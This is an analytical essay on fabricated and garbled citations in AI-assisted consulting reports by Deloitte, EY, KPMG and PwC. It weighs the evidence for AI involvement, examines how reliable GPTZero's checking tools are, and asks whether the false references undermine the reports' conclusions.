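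Rudge's best evidence is how Deloitte corrected the report. In The Guardian's *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* (2025), he said that the firm had replaced false references with "five, six or seven or eight" others. If staff had read a real book and got its title wrong, they could have just corrected the title. Rudge inferred that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source".

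In *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*, Rudge told Patrick that Deloitte had used his colleagues' names to support conclusions inconsistent with their work. He called using AI to write such reports "highly unethical" and wanted rules to ensure that governments get advice "based on real knowledge". According to Graell, when Deloitte first blamed transcription errors, Rudge thought the footnotes would have been absurd even if the cited works had existed.

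Rudge also told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI". This broader argument is easier to dispute, because he treated the new disclosure about the code analysis as a confession when DEWR had agreed to that use of AI in advance. His argument about the replaced references does not depend on this one.

Even Rudge told The Guardian that he hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because its conclusions agreed with a good deal of other evidence.

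Tadros (2025) reported in *Targeted Compliance Framework* that Senator Deborah O'Neill wanted the government to demand a full refund. She called the partial refund "a partial apology for substandard work". She also wanted clients to check who was doing the work and that those people were not using AI. Otherwise, she suggested, clients might be better off with a ChatGPT subscription.

In an Australian Greens press release, Senator Barbara Pocock called for a full refund, arguing that governments hire consultants for knowledge the public service lacks, whereas Deloitte's work "would not pass a first-year university assessment test". But her party also relied on Deloitte's findings in the same press release, saying the report had confirmed that the government could not be sure its welfare penalties were lawful and calling for an end to payment suspensions.

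The Greens' position is not necessarily inconsistent, because a buyer can demand a refund for shoddy work without believing that its conclusions are false. Pocock did not need to claim that nobody can trust the report in order to demand a refund.

DEWR took a position between Deloitte's and the critics'. In letters that DEWR released, its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, told Deloitte that the department had expected "expert advice underpinned by clear evidence", a standard close to Rudge's. But she asked for only the final instalment back. In October a DEWR spokesman told Tadros and Karp that "the substance of the independent review is retained".

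### Incentives to skip the checking

Another explanation starts with the pressures on the people who write the reports. Its parts come from trade journalists, Cremins and GPTZero, and nobody quoted in the coverage puts them all together. No academic who studies consulting appears there as a proponent either. Assembled, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The firms have invested heavily in AI and sell advice about it, so they want their own staff to use it.
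2. AI makes research and drafting much faster, but looking up each source still takes a person's time.
3. A missing check costs nothing unless somebody notices, and a free promotional report has no client to notice.
4. When time is short, staff will therefore cut the checking, even if the firm's policy requires it.

Raconteur reported that EY spent US$1.4 billion launching its AI platform, KPMG announced a US$2 billion investment and Deloitte has committed US$3 billion by 2030. In 2025 the Big Four advertised more jobs for AI specialists than for traditional auditors. On 6 October 2025, three days after DEWR published the corrected welfare report, Anthropic announced a partnership that would make its model Claude available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff, according to Paoli.

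The Management Consultancies Association, a trade body that includes all of the Big Four, surveyed its members and found that 76% used AI for research and about two-thirds used it for written content and automation. Its chief executive, Tamzen Isaacson, told Raconteur that client demand was driving this use and that firms still combined AI with human expertise.

Consultancies are also under commercial pressure. Jones (2025), in *Deloitte’s AI slip-up reveals bigger threat to consulting firms*, wrote that AI systems increasingly do the analysis that firms sell, but that using them may make the firms' work look less valuable. Major consulting firms had laid off about 50,000 people since the start of 2023. Jones attributed the layoffs to AI, a slowdown after the pandemic and cuts in government spending, and did not link them to bad footnotes.

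In its EY investigation, GPTZero blamed the "friction of creating and checking citations" for leading consultants, lawyers and officials to leave the job to AI. Pocock called the result "expensive corner-cutting disguised as consultancy". Cremins described AI without oversight as "a shortcut that carries a prestigious logo on the cover", and warned that clients would start to ask what they were paying for.

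In *Accenture "Upskills" Its Hallucinations Game*, Esau, Mangla and Dandamudi of GPTZero report that some employees at Accenture, a rival consultancy, had been spending up to $1,000 a month on language models before the company capped many Claude accounts at $29. Accenture disputes that the cap is a firm limit. The high spending shows that staff used AI heavily, but not that anyone pressed them to.

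### Too much text to check by hand

GPTZero attributes the errors to volume. Anyone with a language model can produce a long report with dozens of references in minutes, but a person may need hours to look them up. False claims also spread after publication, because other writers and AI systems repeat them. GPTZero argues that even conscientious reviewers will fall behind, so software has to do the first round of checking.

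At the end of its PwC investigation, GPTZero wrote that "those who rely solely on human verification are going to drown under the wave" and invited readers to try its own reference checker.

Hallucinated citations also appear outside consulting, in academic research. One study cited by Raconteur put the number published in major research repositories in 2025 at 146,932. According to GPTZero, three computer science conferences use its checker to screen submissions.

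GPTZero examined how false claims spread and found that a *Canberra Times* article citing EY's guide had run in more than 60 Australian newspapers. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity also drew on the guide in their answers. In its PwC investigation, GPTZero showed that three chatbots repeated claims from the firm's cybersecurity report. Claims repeated elsewhere can persist after a firm takes down its own page.

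The word "solely" matters in GPTZero's warning because the company also uses people to check citations. When it checked papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, its software searched the web and academic databases for each cited work, and a human expert then reviewed every citation the software had flagged (Fortune, 2026). GPTZero says the tool is more than 99% accurate. Its co-founder Edward Tian argued that checking citations differs from detecting AI-written text, where false alarms are a common complaint, because a search can confirm whether a paper exists.

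Rawad Baroud, who runs ZeroGPT, another AI-detection company, also worries about the growth of false information. But he told Raconteur that the danger was greatest where people used AI output "without rigorous human verification", a view closer to the firms' than to GPTZero's.

### Old carelessness made visible

The references may also have been poor before consultants used AI. On this view, consultants have long cited sources vaguely, and few readers have looked them up. A vague reference is hard to prove wrong, but when staff ask a language model to complete one, the model adds a title, date or author that anyone can search for, which makes the weakness obvious. If so, removing AI would make the references harder to fault without making the claims better supported.

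Nobody has publicly defended this explanation in full. The Decoder raised it in its article on PwC, saying that whether this is "really an AI problem" is a "separate question", but did not pursue it. Its earlier article on KPMG had suggested "careless use of AI search" as the likely root cause, attributing the errors to both carelessness and the tool.

Some of GPTZero's findings support the argument. In the KPMG investigation, GPTZero said that short references that are difficult to match to a source are normal in the industry. It also said that people had made many of the errors in PwC's reports, such as printing the same subtitle and paragraph on pages 4 and 10 of *Transforming governance*. But GPTZero took the mixture of human and AI errors as a sign that nobody had fully vetted the reports.

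Pocock told Graell that the Deloitte affair was "not a surprise" after the scandal in which PwC had shared confidential government information about tax policy with clients. Her argument is about the firms' ethics, however, and has little to do with the errors in their footnotes.

The explanation needs an older example, but the coverage of these cases includes no Big Four report from before generative AI with comparable faults. The closest is the 72% figure for loyalty fraud in EY's guide. According to GPTZero, Paystone and Forter were already repeating it in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. But neither company is one of the Big Four, and repeating a real survey's result is much less serious than citing an invented book.

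### Where the explanations part

Several of these explanations could be true at once. They lead to different answers on four questions:

- What caused the errors? Deloitte has admitted that AI produced some of them, but the other firms have not explained theirs. If the same faults would have appeared without AI, the case for old carelessness becomes much stronger.
- Do the errors undermine the conclusions? Deloitte says they do not. Rudge's argument is that a conclusion without a source was unsupported from the start, even if it later turns out to be true.
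- How common are such errors? A lapse by a few people should be rare in firms that normally check their work. Bad incentives or an unmanageable volume of text should produce many more cases, and Flew thought somebody was bound to get caught eventually.
- What would prevent more of them? The firms rely on their existing rules, O'Neill wants clients to verify that consultants have not used AI, and GPTZero recommends automated screening. If incentives are to blame, a firm would also have to give staff the time to check and a reason to do it.

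## How far the errors can be traced to AI

To blame AI for an error, one has to show that somebody used it on the report and that it caused the error. An admission by the firm is the strongest evidence, because the firm can ask its staff what they did. A technical trace, such as a fragment left by an AI tool in a web address, is reliable but usually proves only a narrow point. A pattern of errors typical of language models is weaker evidence, since people make some of the same errors. A score from an AI text detector is the weakest, because readers have nothing to look up.

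### What Deloitte admitted

In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte Australia named the AI tools it had used and said they had produced the citation errors. The revised report contained a separate disclosure, described by Fortune (2025), that covered only the code analysis. It named Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models.

The letter probably doesn't explain every mistake in the report, since people swap first names and misnumber documents without any help.

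Deloitte Canada acknowledged using AI to support a small number of citations, but it did not say that AI had invented the four false ones. AI probably did invent them, because journalists had asked about those four and the firm had little other reason to mention AI. The firm denied that AI wrote the rest of the plan, but offered no evidence beyond its own word.

### Traces in the footnotes

In PwC's cybersecurity report, the web address in reference 4 includes "utm_source=chatgpt.com". Tags like this let website owners see where visitors came from, and ChatGPT adds this one to links in its answers. So the link came from ChatGPT, either directly or through someone else who had copied it.

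The Next Web's *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (2026) treated the tag as one of several "giveaways" of careless AI writing, and eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026) treated it as a sign of "AI-assisted drafting". Both go too far, because a consultant who used ChatGPT as a search engine, read the article it found and wrote the paragraph unaided would leave the same tag. GPTZero also noticed that no footnote in the text corresponds to reference 4, so the tag can't be tied to any particular claim.

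Footnote 133 in Deloitte's Australian report ends with "dewr.gov.au+2", and DEWR's list shows footnote 121 ending with "digital.gov.au+10digital.gov." Both strings resemble ChatGPT's link labels, which give the name of a site and the number of further sources. The resemblance isn't proof, but a person would have little apparent reason to type "+10" after a complete address.

Labels of this kind come with web searches. If the strings are such labels, the tool was probably looking up at least some of the sources as well as formatting the citations, which would add to Deloitte's account.

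DEWR's staff found the page cited in footnote 133 and a later version of the document cited in footnote 121. The footnotes citing nonexistent books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford have no web address, and so no ChatGPT tag. This is expected, because a chatbot has no page to tag when it makes up a title. The absence of a tag is therefore poor evidence that a firm did not use AI. KPMG's references contain no web addresses, so the tag could not have appeared in them.

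### Errors that people rarely make

GPTZero has rules for separating human errors from AI errors. It attributes spelling mistakes, misnumbered references, incomplete addresses and copying slips to people. It treats some errors as ambiguous, including a publisher's name repeated within one reference, which citation software can cause. PwC's cybersecurity report dates a 2020 attack on Mumbai's power grid to 2021, and GPTZero doesn't attribute that error to AI either.

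The errors it does attribute to AI include invented authors and journals, titles paraphrased or blended from several works, and first names guessed from an initial. It illustrates the distinction with "Deep learning", a 2015 article in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It treats the misspelling "Deep leaning" as an ordinary flaw, but a reference to "Deep learning" by "Samuel LeCun Jackson", published in "Science & Nature" in 2021, as a hallucination.

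GPTZero's rules are sensible but not entirely consistent. It lists dropping an author as an AI error, but one of its examples of an ordinary flaw also omits an author. It also gives no figures for how often people make each kind of mistake, so "rare in human-written text" is a judgment based on experience.

Many references in PwC's *Agentic AI* use the title in a web page's code instead of the headline on the page, often with a vertical bar and the site's name. GPTZero considers this a sign of AI, but it is weaker evidence because browsers show the same title on the page's tab and save it in bookmarks, so a person could easily have copied it.

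The most convincing sign of AI use is the pattern of dead links in EY's guide. Besides the broken Forbes and BleepingComputer addresses, GPTZero lists dead links to two articles in *Wired* and one on the blog of Cisco Talos, a security research group. One dead link would mean little, but these addresses are specific and correctly formatted for each site, and GPTZero could find no trace of most of the articles. People usually copy web addresses and have no reason to invent them, while Rao and colleagues found that commercial AI systems regularly produce addresses that never existed.

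EY may have copied its McKinsey reference from a blog, so the AI that invented a reference isn't necessarily the one the firm's staff used. It's unlikely, though, that EY copied the whole list from AI hallucinations in other people's work.

GPTZero "suspects" that KPMG's authors used an AI referencing tool for the report, because similar errors run through most of the reference list. Titles are paraphrased, and an article's subject is often listed as its author, as when an article about BNP Paribas is credited to BNP Paribas. Some of this could be innocent, because KPMG put the name of the company discussed first in most entries, and a person might have chosen that layout and written a short description in place of each title.

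A layout doesn't explain the wrong dates, or why the altered titles fit the report's theme better than the originals. "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance", a press release about a transport industry group, became "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications". "UNIQLO: Digital Transformation Strategy" became "AI in Retail Ecosystems: Digital Innovation Insights". GPTZero's theory is that somebody asked an AI research tool for companies using AI agents in each country, and the tool gave examples whether or not it had found any. An overenthusiastic marketing team could also have exaggerated the titles to fit the theme, but if it had been working from the web pages, it would probably have copied more of them correctly.

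For PwC, the strongest sign of AI use is the invented study of air quality in Riyadh. Other signs are less persuasive. PwC cited three different sources within two pages for the claim that human error causes 90% of traffic accidents. Paul Esau of GPTZero said "no human" would do that, according to eWeek, but a report with several authors can easily repeat a claim. PwC also cited a teenage blogger's post on Medium, where anyone can publish, as evidence about an automation project at the bank JPMorgan, but either a person or an AI could have chosen that poor source.

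### How GPTZero's reference checker works

GPTZero runs its checker on the reports that its automated search collects. The checker looks up each cited work's authors, title, place of publication and link, according to Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. It flags a reference if it finds no match or only a partial one. A GPTZero employee verified the results for EY by hand, as with the NeurIPS papers.

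The checker is an AI agent that GPTZero says it trained in house. A search can show that a reference matches nothing online, but GPTZero has to infer the cause from its rules about human and AI errors. In its technical report on the tool, GPTZero concedes that a scan provides evidence but cannot guarantee that a flagged reference came from AI.

GPTZero says its checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed references. It also says false alarms are more common than misses, because the tool flags anything it can't verify online. GPTZero gives no rate for false alarms in its investigations. Even a low rate could account for many of the flagged references, because most references in most reports are real.

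Suppose the checker scans 1,000 references, of which 5% are false, and flags 99% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. (The 5% and the 10% are assumptions.)

| | References | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | 50 | 49.5 |
| True | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 144.5 |

Only about a third of the flags (49.5 of 144.5) would be correct. If half of the references were false, about 91% of the same checker's flags would be correct (495 of 545). A flag in a list as bad as EY's is therefore more likely to be correct than one in a mostly sound list.

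Manual review matters most for the sound lists. In the first example, if a reviewer removed 90% of the false alarms and kept all the correct flags, the share of flags that were correct would rise from a third to 84%.

GPTZero's claim of more than 99% accuracy is hard to reconcile with its other statements. If its tool misses 1% of flawed references and wrongly flags more than 1% of sound ones, its overall accuracy must be below 99%, whatever the mix of the two. The company may have meant the share of flawed references the tool catches, or its accuracy after a person has reviewed the results.

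Deloitte's Australian report provides a rough outside test of GPTZero's checker, which identified more than 30 issues in the report's 141 citations, including 19 hallucinations. DEWR staff checked by hand, and for 21 entries they either could not find the source or said that it did not exist. The two totals are encouragingly close, although DEWR counted entries somewhat differently and similar totals don't prove that both checks flagged the same references.

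### What a detector's score means

GPTZero's other product, the text detector, examines the prose. It gave *Transforming governance* an 84% chance of being entirely AI-generated, and 100% without the endmatter, including the references. It rated several of KPMG's case studies as likely to be AI-generated.

The 84% is the software's confidence that AI wrote the whole report, not the share of the report that AI wrote, which GPTZero says its detector treats as a separate quantity. The 72% for EY's guide appears to be a share, but the subject line of the news release that Going Concern received doesn't make that clear. No detector can be certain, so even a score of 100% could be wrong.

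The published error rates vary widely:

- GPTZero reports accuracy of about 99% in 2026 on a benchmark from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. This is the company's own account of its performance.
- A wiki, AI Agent Knowledge Base, gives a result for GPTZero on RAID, a public collection of human and AI texts. The detector caught 95.7% of the AI texts at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones.
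- The same wiki summarises a study covering 32 university courses, in which GPTZero wrongly flagged 18% of human work and missed 32% of AI text. That study dates from 2023, GPTZero's first year, so it is a poor guide to the current version.

None of these figures comes from a test on consulting reports. Consultants wrote formulaically long before ChatGPT, and a detector that does well on student essays may do worse on their prose. GPTZero cites PwC's description of Citizen Pulse, "a promise to honour each voice", as an example of AI-generated abstraction, but people have written similar phrases in brochures for decades.

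The organisers of NeurIPS had a similar problem in 2026 with Pangram, a rival detector. Pangram gave a score of 100% to 273 of the 969 submissions to the conference's track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Internal and external audits had put Pangram's false alarm rate below 0.1%, or less than one false alarm in 969 human-written papers. The organisers still found the result surprisingly high, because Pangram had flagged only 1% of the papers accepted by another conference, ICLR.

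They therefore ran Pangram on papers in a similar style from the 2022 and 2025 editions of a third conference. The 2022 papers are a good control because they predate ChatGPT, so a flag on one of them is almost certainly a false alarm. GPTZero could do the same with Big Four reports from before 2022, but its investigations of EY, KPMG and PwC include no such comparison.

A Pangram score of 100% means that every word falls within a passage where Pangram detected some AI writing. NeurIPS also warned that this doesn't mean AI wrote all of the text.

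Even an accurate detector wouldn't reveal where a false reference came from. GPTZero found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, but its chief executive, Edward Tian, said only around half of those papers were likely to be AI-generated or had relied heavily on AI. The NeurIPS board suggested to Goldman that an author might have given a model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted reference. Deloitte Australia's staff did something very similar. In such cases people could have written all the prose, and a detector would correctly give it a low score.

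GPTZero argues that its two tools support each other, because the PwC reports with false references also tend to have high detector scores and unsupported claims. The Decoder repeated this argument. But there are only four reports, with two, one, one and zero vibe citations, which is too few to establish a correlation. GPTZero had also chosen them because they looked suspicious.

### GPTZero's interest and the *Financial Times*'s checks

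GPTZero makes money from the problem it investigates. It raised $10 million from investors in 2024, and ICLR hired it to check submissions after it had found 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review, according to Goldman. A communications firm sent GPTZero's EY findings to journalists. In an article promoting its checker, GPTZero divided Deloitte's A$98,000 refund by 19 hallucinations to get about A$5,000 per fabricated citation, although the refund did not depend on how many references were false.

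Readers of the press coverage may not have known about this interest. The *Financial Times* called GPTZero a "research group" in the article that Swissinfo republished as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, and other outlets used the same description.

The company has an incentive to pick the worst reports, count doubtful cases as errors and write dramatic headlines. But it publishes the individual references it doubts, with its reasons, so anyone can repeat its searches, and most of its verdicts hold up when they do. Its detector scores are harder to check, so its commercial interest is a stronger reason to discount them.

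The *Financial Times* made a second check in two cases. For KPMG, it contacted the organisations in the case studies, and UBS said it would ask KPMG to remove the false claims. But UBS cannot know how KPMG came to write them. The newspaper wrote in the article that the case studies "appear to have been based on AI hallucinations", which is more cautious than the headline.

As *International Accounting Bulletin* describes it, the *Financial Times*' check confirmed the PwC errors but not their cause. The article attributes the EY findings to GPTZero and mentions no separate check by the newspaper.

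### The verdict on each case

| Report | Best evidence that AI caused errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Letter naming the tools and blaming them for the citation errors | Admitted |
| Deloitte Canada | Statement that AI supported a small number of citations | Admitted, in general terms |
| EY Canada | Plausible web addresses for articles that cannot be found | Strongly indicated |
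| KPMG International | Paraphrased titles that drift towards AI, with wrong authors and dates | Strongly indicated |
| PwC Middle East, cybersecurity report | Invented Riyadh study and a link from ChatGPT | Strongly indicated |
| PwC Middle East, other three reports | Detector scores, odd sources and one clearly altered reference | Unconfirmed |

The evidence that AI caused the errors is weaker for KPMG than for EY, because GPTZero didn't show that any of KPMG's sources was invented outright. The AI Incident Database reasonably describes the system and the extent of AI's involvement as "unconfirmed". Still, so many rewritten titles are difficult to explain unless a tool was working from summaries.

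The verdicts on EY and the PwC cybersecurity report apply mainly to the references. The evidence that AI also wrote the text comes largely from GPTZero's detector and the company's impressions of the style. EY, KPMG and PwC could settle the matter by asking the people who worked on the reports and publishing their answers.

*Transforming governance* received the most attention of the four PwC reports, partly because of the 84% score. There is little evidence of what caused its errors, though, and its two vibe citations may just be careless labels. The statement that four governments use Citizen Pulse is a much more serious problem, but a person trying to sell the product could have written it without AI.

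## Whether false references undermine a report's conclusions

Deloitte has argued more openly than the other firms that its conclusions survive the errors. It never set out the whole argument in one place, but its letters to DEWR and the revised Australian report supply the parts:

1. Only the footnotes and the reference list contain errors.
2. The findings rest on other evidence, namely interviews with officials, DEWR's documents and an analysis of the computer system.
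3. Correcting the references therefore leaves the findings and recommendations as they were.

Deloitte had to abandon the claim about footnotes within weeks. The claim about evidence holds up fairly well for the findings but less well for the recommendations.

### The error outside the footnotes

The invented quotation from the Amato case was in the main text, so the first premise was false. Deloitte conceded this in its 26 September 2025 letter to DEWR, but still maintained that the findings were unaffected.

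It might still be true that the error in the main text did not affect the findings. Deloitte used the Amato case as an example in its chapter on IT defects, and it learned of the defects from DEWR's records and staff. In the revised report, Deloitte replaced the invented words with real ones from the notes to the court's orders, which make much the same point about robodebt. Justice Davies wrote there that officials had "no material" capable of supporting the conclusion that Amato owed a debt.

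The invented sentences stated a general rule about who must prove a debt, whereas the real orders in Amato ended one dispute on terms both sides had accepted. In the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025), Rudge said that Deloitte had treated Amato as a decided case, which suggested carelessness at best. He considered misquoting a judge worse than misciting an academic because it misstated the law to the government.

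The purpose of Deloitte's review was to compare computer code with legislation, so the report's notice that it is not legal advice is a weak defence.

### What the findings rest on

Deloitte's main finding was that DEWR could not trace the rules in its system back to the law. Deloitte compared 368 rules with the system's code and rated only 83 (23%) as fully met, meaning that the rule had a clear basis in law or policy and the code carried it out as specified. It rated 192 as partly met and 62 as not met, and found no evidence either way for the other 31. Deloitte warned that the ratings were somewhat subjective. Officials also told its interviewers that no document linked the rules to the legislation. None of this evidence depends on any law book the report cited, whether or not the book exists.

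Readers don't need to trust Deloitte to believe one part of the picture, that the system had operated unlawfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that 964 people had their income support unlawfully cancelled under one section of the Social Security (Administration) Act. DEWR's head had told the Ombudsman about the problem on 4 December 2024, almost three weeks before DEWR hired Deloitte.

Readers have to take most of Deloitte's other findings partly on trust. Deloitte identified its interviewees only by codes such as MR05 and kept the records on file. Its code analysis involved the AI tool that DEWR had approved. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed both the tool's output and the citations, and nobody has reported an error in the code analysis. The ratings run to more than 200 pages, according to DEWR's *Statement from the Secretary in response to the independent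 assurance review*. DEWR holds the code and could check the ratings, but members of the public can't.

The public could check only the references to published works, and many of those were false. The best reason to care about a false reference, even when no finding depends on it, is that it is evidence of how carefully the firm worked. Deloitte says its staff formatted the citations in a separate step at the end, so careless citations are only weak evidence of carelessness in the code analysis, although the same team reviewed both.

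Deloitte also changed its description of the academic literature in the revised Final Report, calling such works "supplementary sources". The original Statement of Assurance had listed a review of academic literature among six "procedures and sources of evidence" behind Deloitte's findings, and the first example in the footnote was the invented book about Centrelink. The revised Statement, *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, keeps the line about academic literature, but the footnote now begins with an article by Terry Carney.

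The report's comparison of Australia's system with those of New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden did depend heavily on published sources, because Deloitte's interviews and code analysis covered only DEWR's system. Page 94 of the original report has a footnote for each of the four countries, and DEWR's staff could not find the Swedish source. By then, InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* had reported, in August 2025, that Australia trailed the other four countries in all six categories. Deloitte may well have been right about Sweden, but readers could not have confirmed it from that footnote.

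### Evidence, illustration and decoration

How much damage a false reference does depends on what it was for.

A reference is evidence when the reader has no other reason to believe the claim. Deloitte cited published research for its claim that people make errors in 5% to 6.5% of manual data processing, and compared this with an error rate below 0.1% for DEWR's system. If that research did not exist, neither the human error rate nor the comparison would have any basis.

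An illustrative reference gives an example of a claim that has other support. The Amato case illustrates the danger of automated decisions, and if it turns out to be wrong, the writer can look for another example. A decorative reference is weaker still, because it shows only that the writer knows the literature or that respectable people agree. Removing it doesn't change the reader's reasons for believing the claim.

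Comparing the revised report with the original shows what roles some of the false references played. The footnotes are in nearly the same order in both versions, so readers can match them with fair confidence, although Deloitte also made small edits to the text.

| Statement in the revised report | Original source | Sources in the revised report | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability is essential to the rule of law | Invented book about Centrelink | Five works | Decoration |
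| DEWR cannot readily explain or audit decisions that affect people's rights | Invented book on administrative discretion | Four works | Decoration |
| Flaws in automated systems can produce unlawful decisions in large numbers | Invented book about Centrelink | The same four works | Illustration at most |
| Research shows that companies often release software with known defects | Study of software releases that DEWR could not find | Three works | Evidence |

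The statement about DEWR's decisions is an important finding, but the evidence for it was Deloitte's own examination of the system. A general book on administrative law could never have been evidence for it. The firm's defence therefore works here, but it means admitting that the footnote did not support the finding.

The argument is weaker for the statement about software companies, because that statement was presented as a research finding. Newsday reported that the revised version no longer contained references to nonexistent reports attributed to software engineering experts. If the original study did not exist, Deloitte had given readers no research to support the statement, although it is plausible and plays only a small part in the findings about DEWR.

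### One chapter for six footnotes

An annexure to Deloitte's letter of 22 August listed false references and their corrections. Deloitte replaced all six footnotes to the invented Centrelink book with one real work, "Laws for Machines and Machine-made Laws", a chapter that Lisa Burton Crawford wrote with Lyria Bennett Moses and Janina Boughey. It gave no page numbers in the annexure and proposed no changes to the statements that the footnotes supported.

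On a charitable reading, the text never depended on the false details, because staff had a real source, the AI tool garbled it while formatting the citations, and Deloitte then restored it. This fits what the firm told Finance, that staff had given the tool a complete source list. The invented book and the real chapter also share an author, publisher and year.

The speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" is an even better example of a garbled reference. In the revised report, Deloitte cites a speech on automated decision-making that Justice Melissa Perry gave in Cambridge on 15 September 2014. The original footnote had the wrong first name, title and venue but the right date, which is hard to explain unless the footnote was based on a real reference.

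On a less charitable reading, Deloitte wrote the statements first and found support for them after the journalist called. The page numbers suggest this, because the six cited ranges all fall between pages 45 and 125, but the real chapter starts on page 232, according to the revised report. Anyone who had consulted the chapter for these statements would have cited later pages.

Two of the people best placed to judge also doubted that Deloitte had only got the references wrong. Boughey told the Australian Financial Review that the new sources did not support one of the citations and might support two others, "though not in any particularised way". She doubted that the statements came from reading the work. Burton Crawford agreed, and was not convinced that Deloitte had "simply cited the wrong publications".

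The other replacements in the annexure look worse. Deloitte replaced the invented Adams article on social security with a real one by the same author about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner, published in a different journal and year, and added a second source by other authors. It replaced the invented Crawford book on administrative discretion with a 2020 collection of essays that she had co-edited. DEWR's staff, trying to identify the same book, had suggested her 2017 book on the constitution. A false reference that fits two real works about equally well is weak evidence of what anybody read.

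Garbling is the more likely explanation for the Perry speech, and a later search is the more likely one for the Adams article. The Centrelink book may involve both. The real chapter could have been on the source list even if nobody used it to write those six passages. In that case, readers would still have been misled, because the six precise page ranges implied that somebody had.

Deloitte's replacement references had grown in number in the revised report, and it introduced many of them with "See, eg" ("see, for example"), which is a weaker claim than citing a book outright. Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that the revised report contained new citation errors. One is visible without looking anything up. Deloitte gives the date 2001 for a paper from the proceedings of a 2021 conference, one of the five works that replaced the invented book on page 52.

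### The dispute over Terry Carney's article

Carney's article was real, and Deloitte had only got its title wrong. The dispute was about whether it supported one of Deloitte's recommendations.

Deloitte recommended that DEWR develop an overall strategy for building and managing the system, including principles to make it modular, meaning made of separate parts that engineers can change without rewriting the rest. The journalist objected that Carney's article actually argued against "excessive restricted conditionality". Conditionality means making welfare payments depend on the recipient's behaviour, as mutual obligations do.

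In its letter to DEWR, Deloitte called the objection "largely academic in nature and in our view misguided". It said Carney blamed excessive conditionality for rigid systems that treat everyone alike. Deloitte argued that a modular system would help solve that problem by leaving room for human assessment and for different levels of automation in simple and complex cases.

Deloitte is right that the two positions are compatible, since one can believe both that welfare conditions are too strict and that software should be modular. But a source must support a recommendation, not just be consistent with it. In its reply, Deloitte attributed the complaint about rigid systems to Carney and the case for modular design to itself, and it cited no passage in which Carney recommends such a design. By that account, the article illustrates the problem with rigid systems but isn't evidence that modular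 design would fix it.

This matters because, by DEWR's list, ten of the twelve footnotes in the recommendations chapter (21 to 32) cite this article. Interviews and code analysis can show that a system is badly built, but they don't by themselves show which repair will work. Deloitte's assurance covered both findings and recommendations, but its evidence for the findings was much stronger.

### Where the false statements were the content

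The defence that false references leave a report's conclusions intact is weaker when a claim depends more on the false source. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) says that in the Canadian health plan, Deloitte drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from papers that did not exist. Those claims therefore lost the only support shown to readers.

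The argument that a report's conclusions can survive false references fails for KPMG's case studies. UBS and Swiss Federal Railways rejected KPMG's descriptions of their AI agents, so correcting the footnotes would only have made it clearer that the text was wrong. KPMG could still defend its customer survey scores, but not its account of what companies were doing with AI agents, which consisted of these case studies.

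PwC's statements that four governments use Citizen Pulse have the same problem, because they were the selling point. According to GPTZero, PwC also wrote that Citizen Pulse was transforming "governance structures across the region". In the cybersecurity report, PwC claimed that governments in the region were aligning their rules with United Nations regulations on vehicles, but the press release it cited mentions no such governments. Unlike KPMG's statements about UBS, these could be true, but they describe what particular governments are doing, and general consulting expertise is no substitute for evidence of that.

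More depends on the references in these cases than on most of Deloitte's Australian footnotes. If we delete the false references and everything that only they support, the Australian report loses a few sentences and part of a comparison, while *Transforming governance* loses its four examples of governments using the product it promotes.

### Newspapers and chatbots

People who meet a faulty report's claims second-hand usually don't know that there is anything to correct.

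EY's guide to loyalty fraud reached the public through the *Canberra Times* article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. Syndicated papers generally reprint a story without checking it again, so this was one journalist's mistake copied many times. But readers still saw a local newspaper citing one of the world's largest accounting firms, and had no reason to suspect that most of the guide's sources could not be found.

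EY probably took one false reference, to the supposed McKinsey report, from a fintech blog. If EY repeats a claim from a blogger with something to sell, and a newspaper then repeats it from EY, the claim can gain authority at each step without anybody adding evidence.

Chatbots can also copy a report's claims. GPTZero published screenshots of Perplexity's Sonar 2, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 repeating claims from PwC's cybersecurity report. This can happen without anyone reading the report, but a search engine must have indexed it, the chatbot must be able to open it, and the report's wording must be close enough to the user's question. Specialised subjects are probably the most vulnerable, because there are fewer good sources to find on, for example, the security of electric car chargers in the Gulf.

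GPTZero calls this "poisoning the well", which is a rather strong term for evidence from three conversations. The conversations show that chatbots can repeat the claims, but not how often they do or whether anyone acted on the answers. Still, PwC left the cybersecurity report online without a correction note, so chatbots could keep finding it.

### Whether anyone acted on a false claim

No client or government decision has been publicly traced to a false reference in any of these reports.

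A decision based on one of these reports is most likely to be found in the Australian welfare system, because DEWR used Deloitte's work. But the system's biggest decisions came before Deloitte delivered its Statement of Assurance in June 2025. A table in the revised report lists four occasions between July 2024 and March 2025 when DEWR or its head paused cancellations or reductions of payments. The Australian Greens attributed the pause to legal advice that the practice was unlawful.

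It is harder to rule out that Deloitte's report influenced later decisions. DEWR says it took immediate steps on the urgent actions Deloitte had identified. The government also announced A$44 million to fix the system, largely to pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). The article discusses the money alongside the Ombudsman's second report, and the Ombudsman's findings would justify the spending on their own. Shepparton News likewise linked the continuing pause to the Ombudsman's findings.

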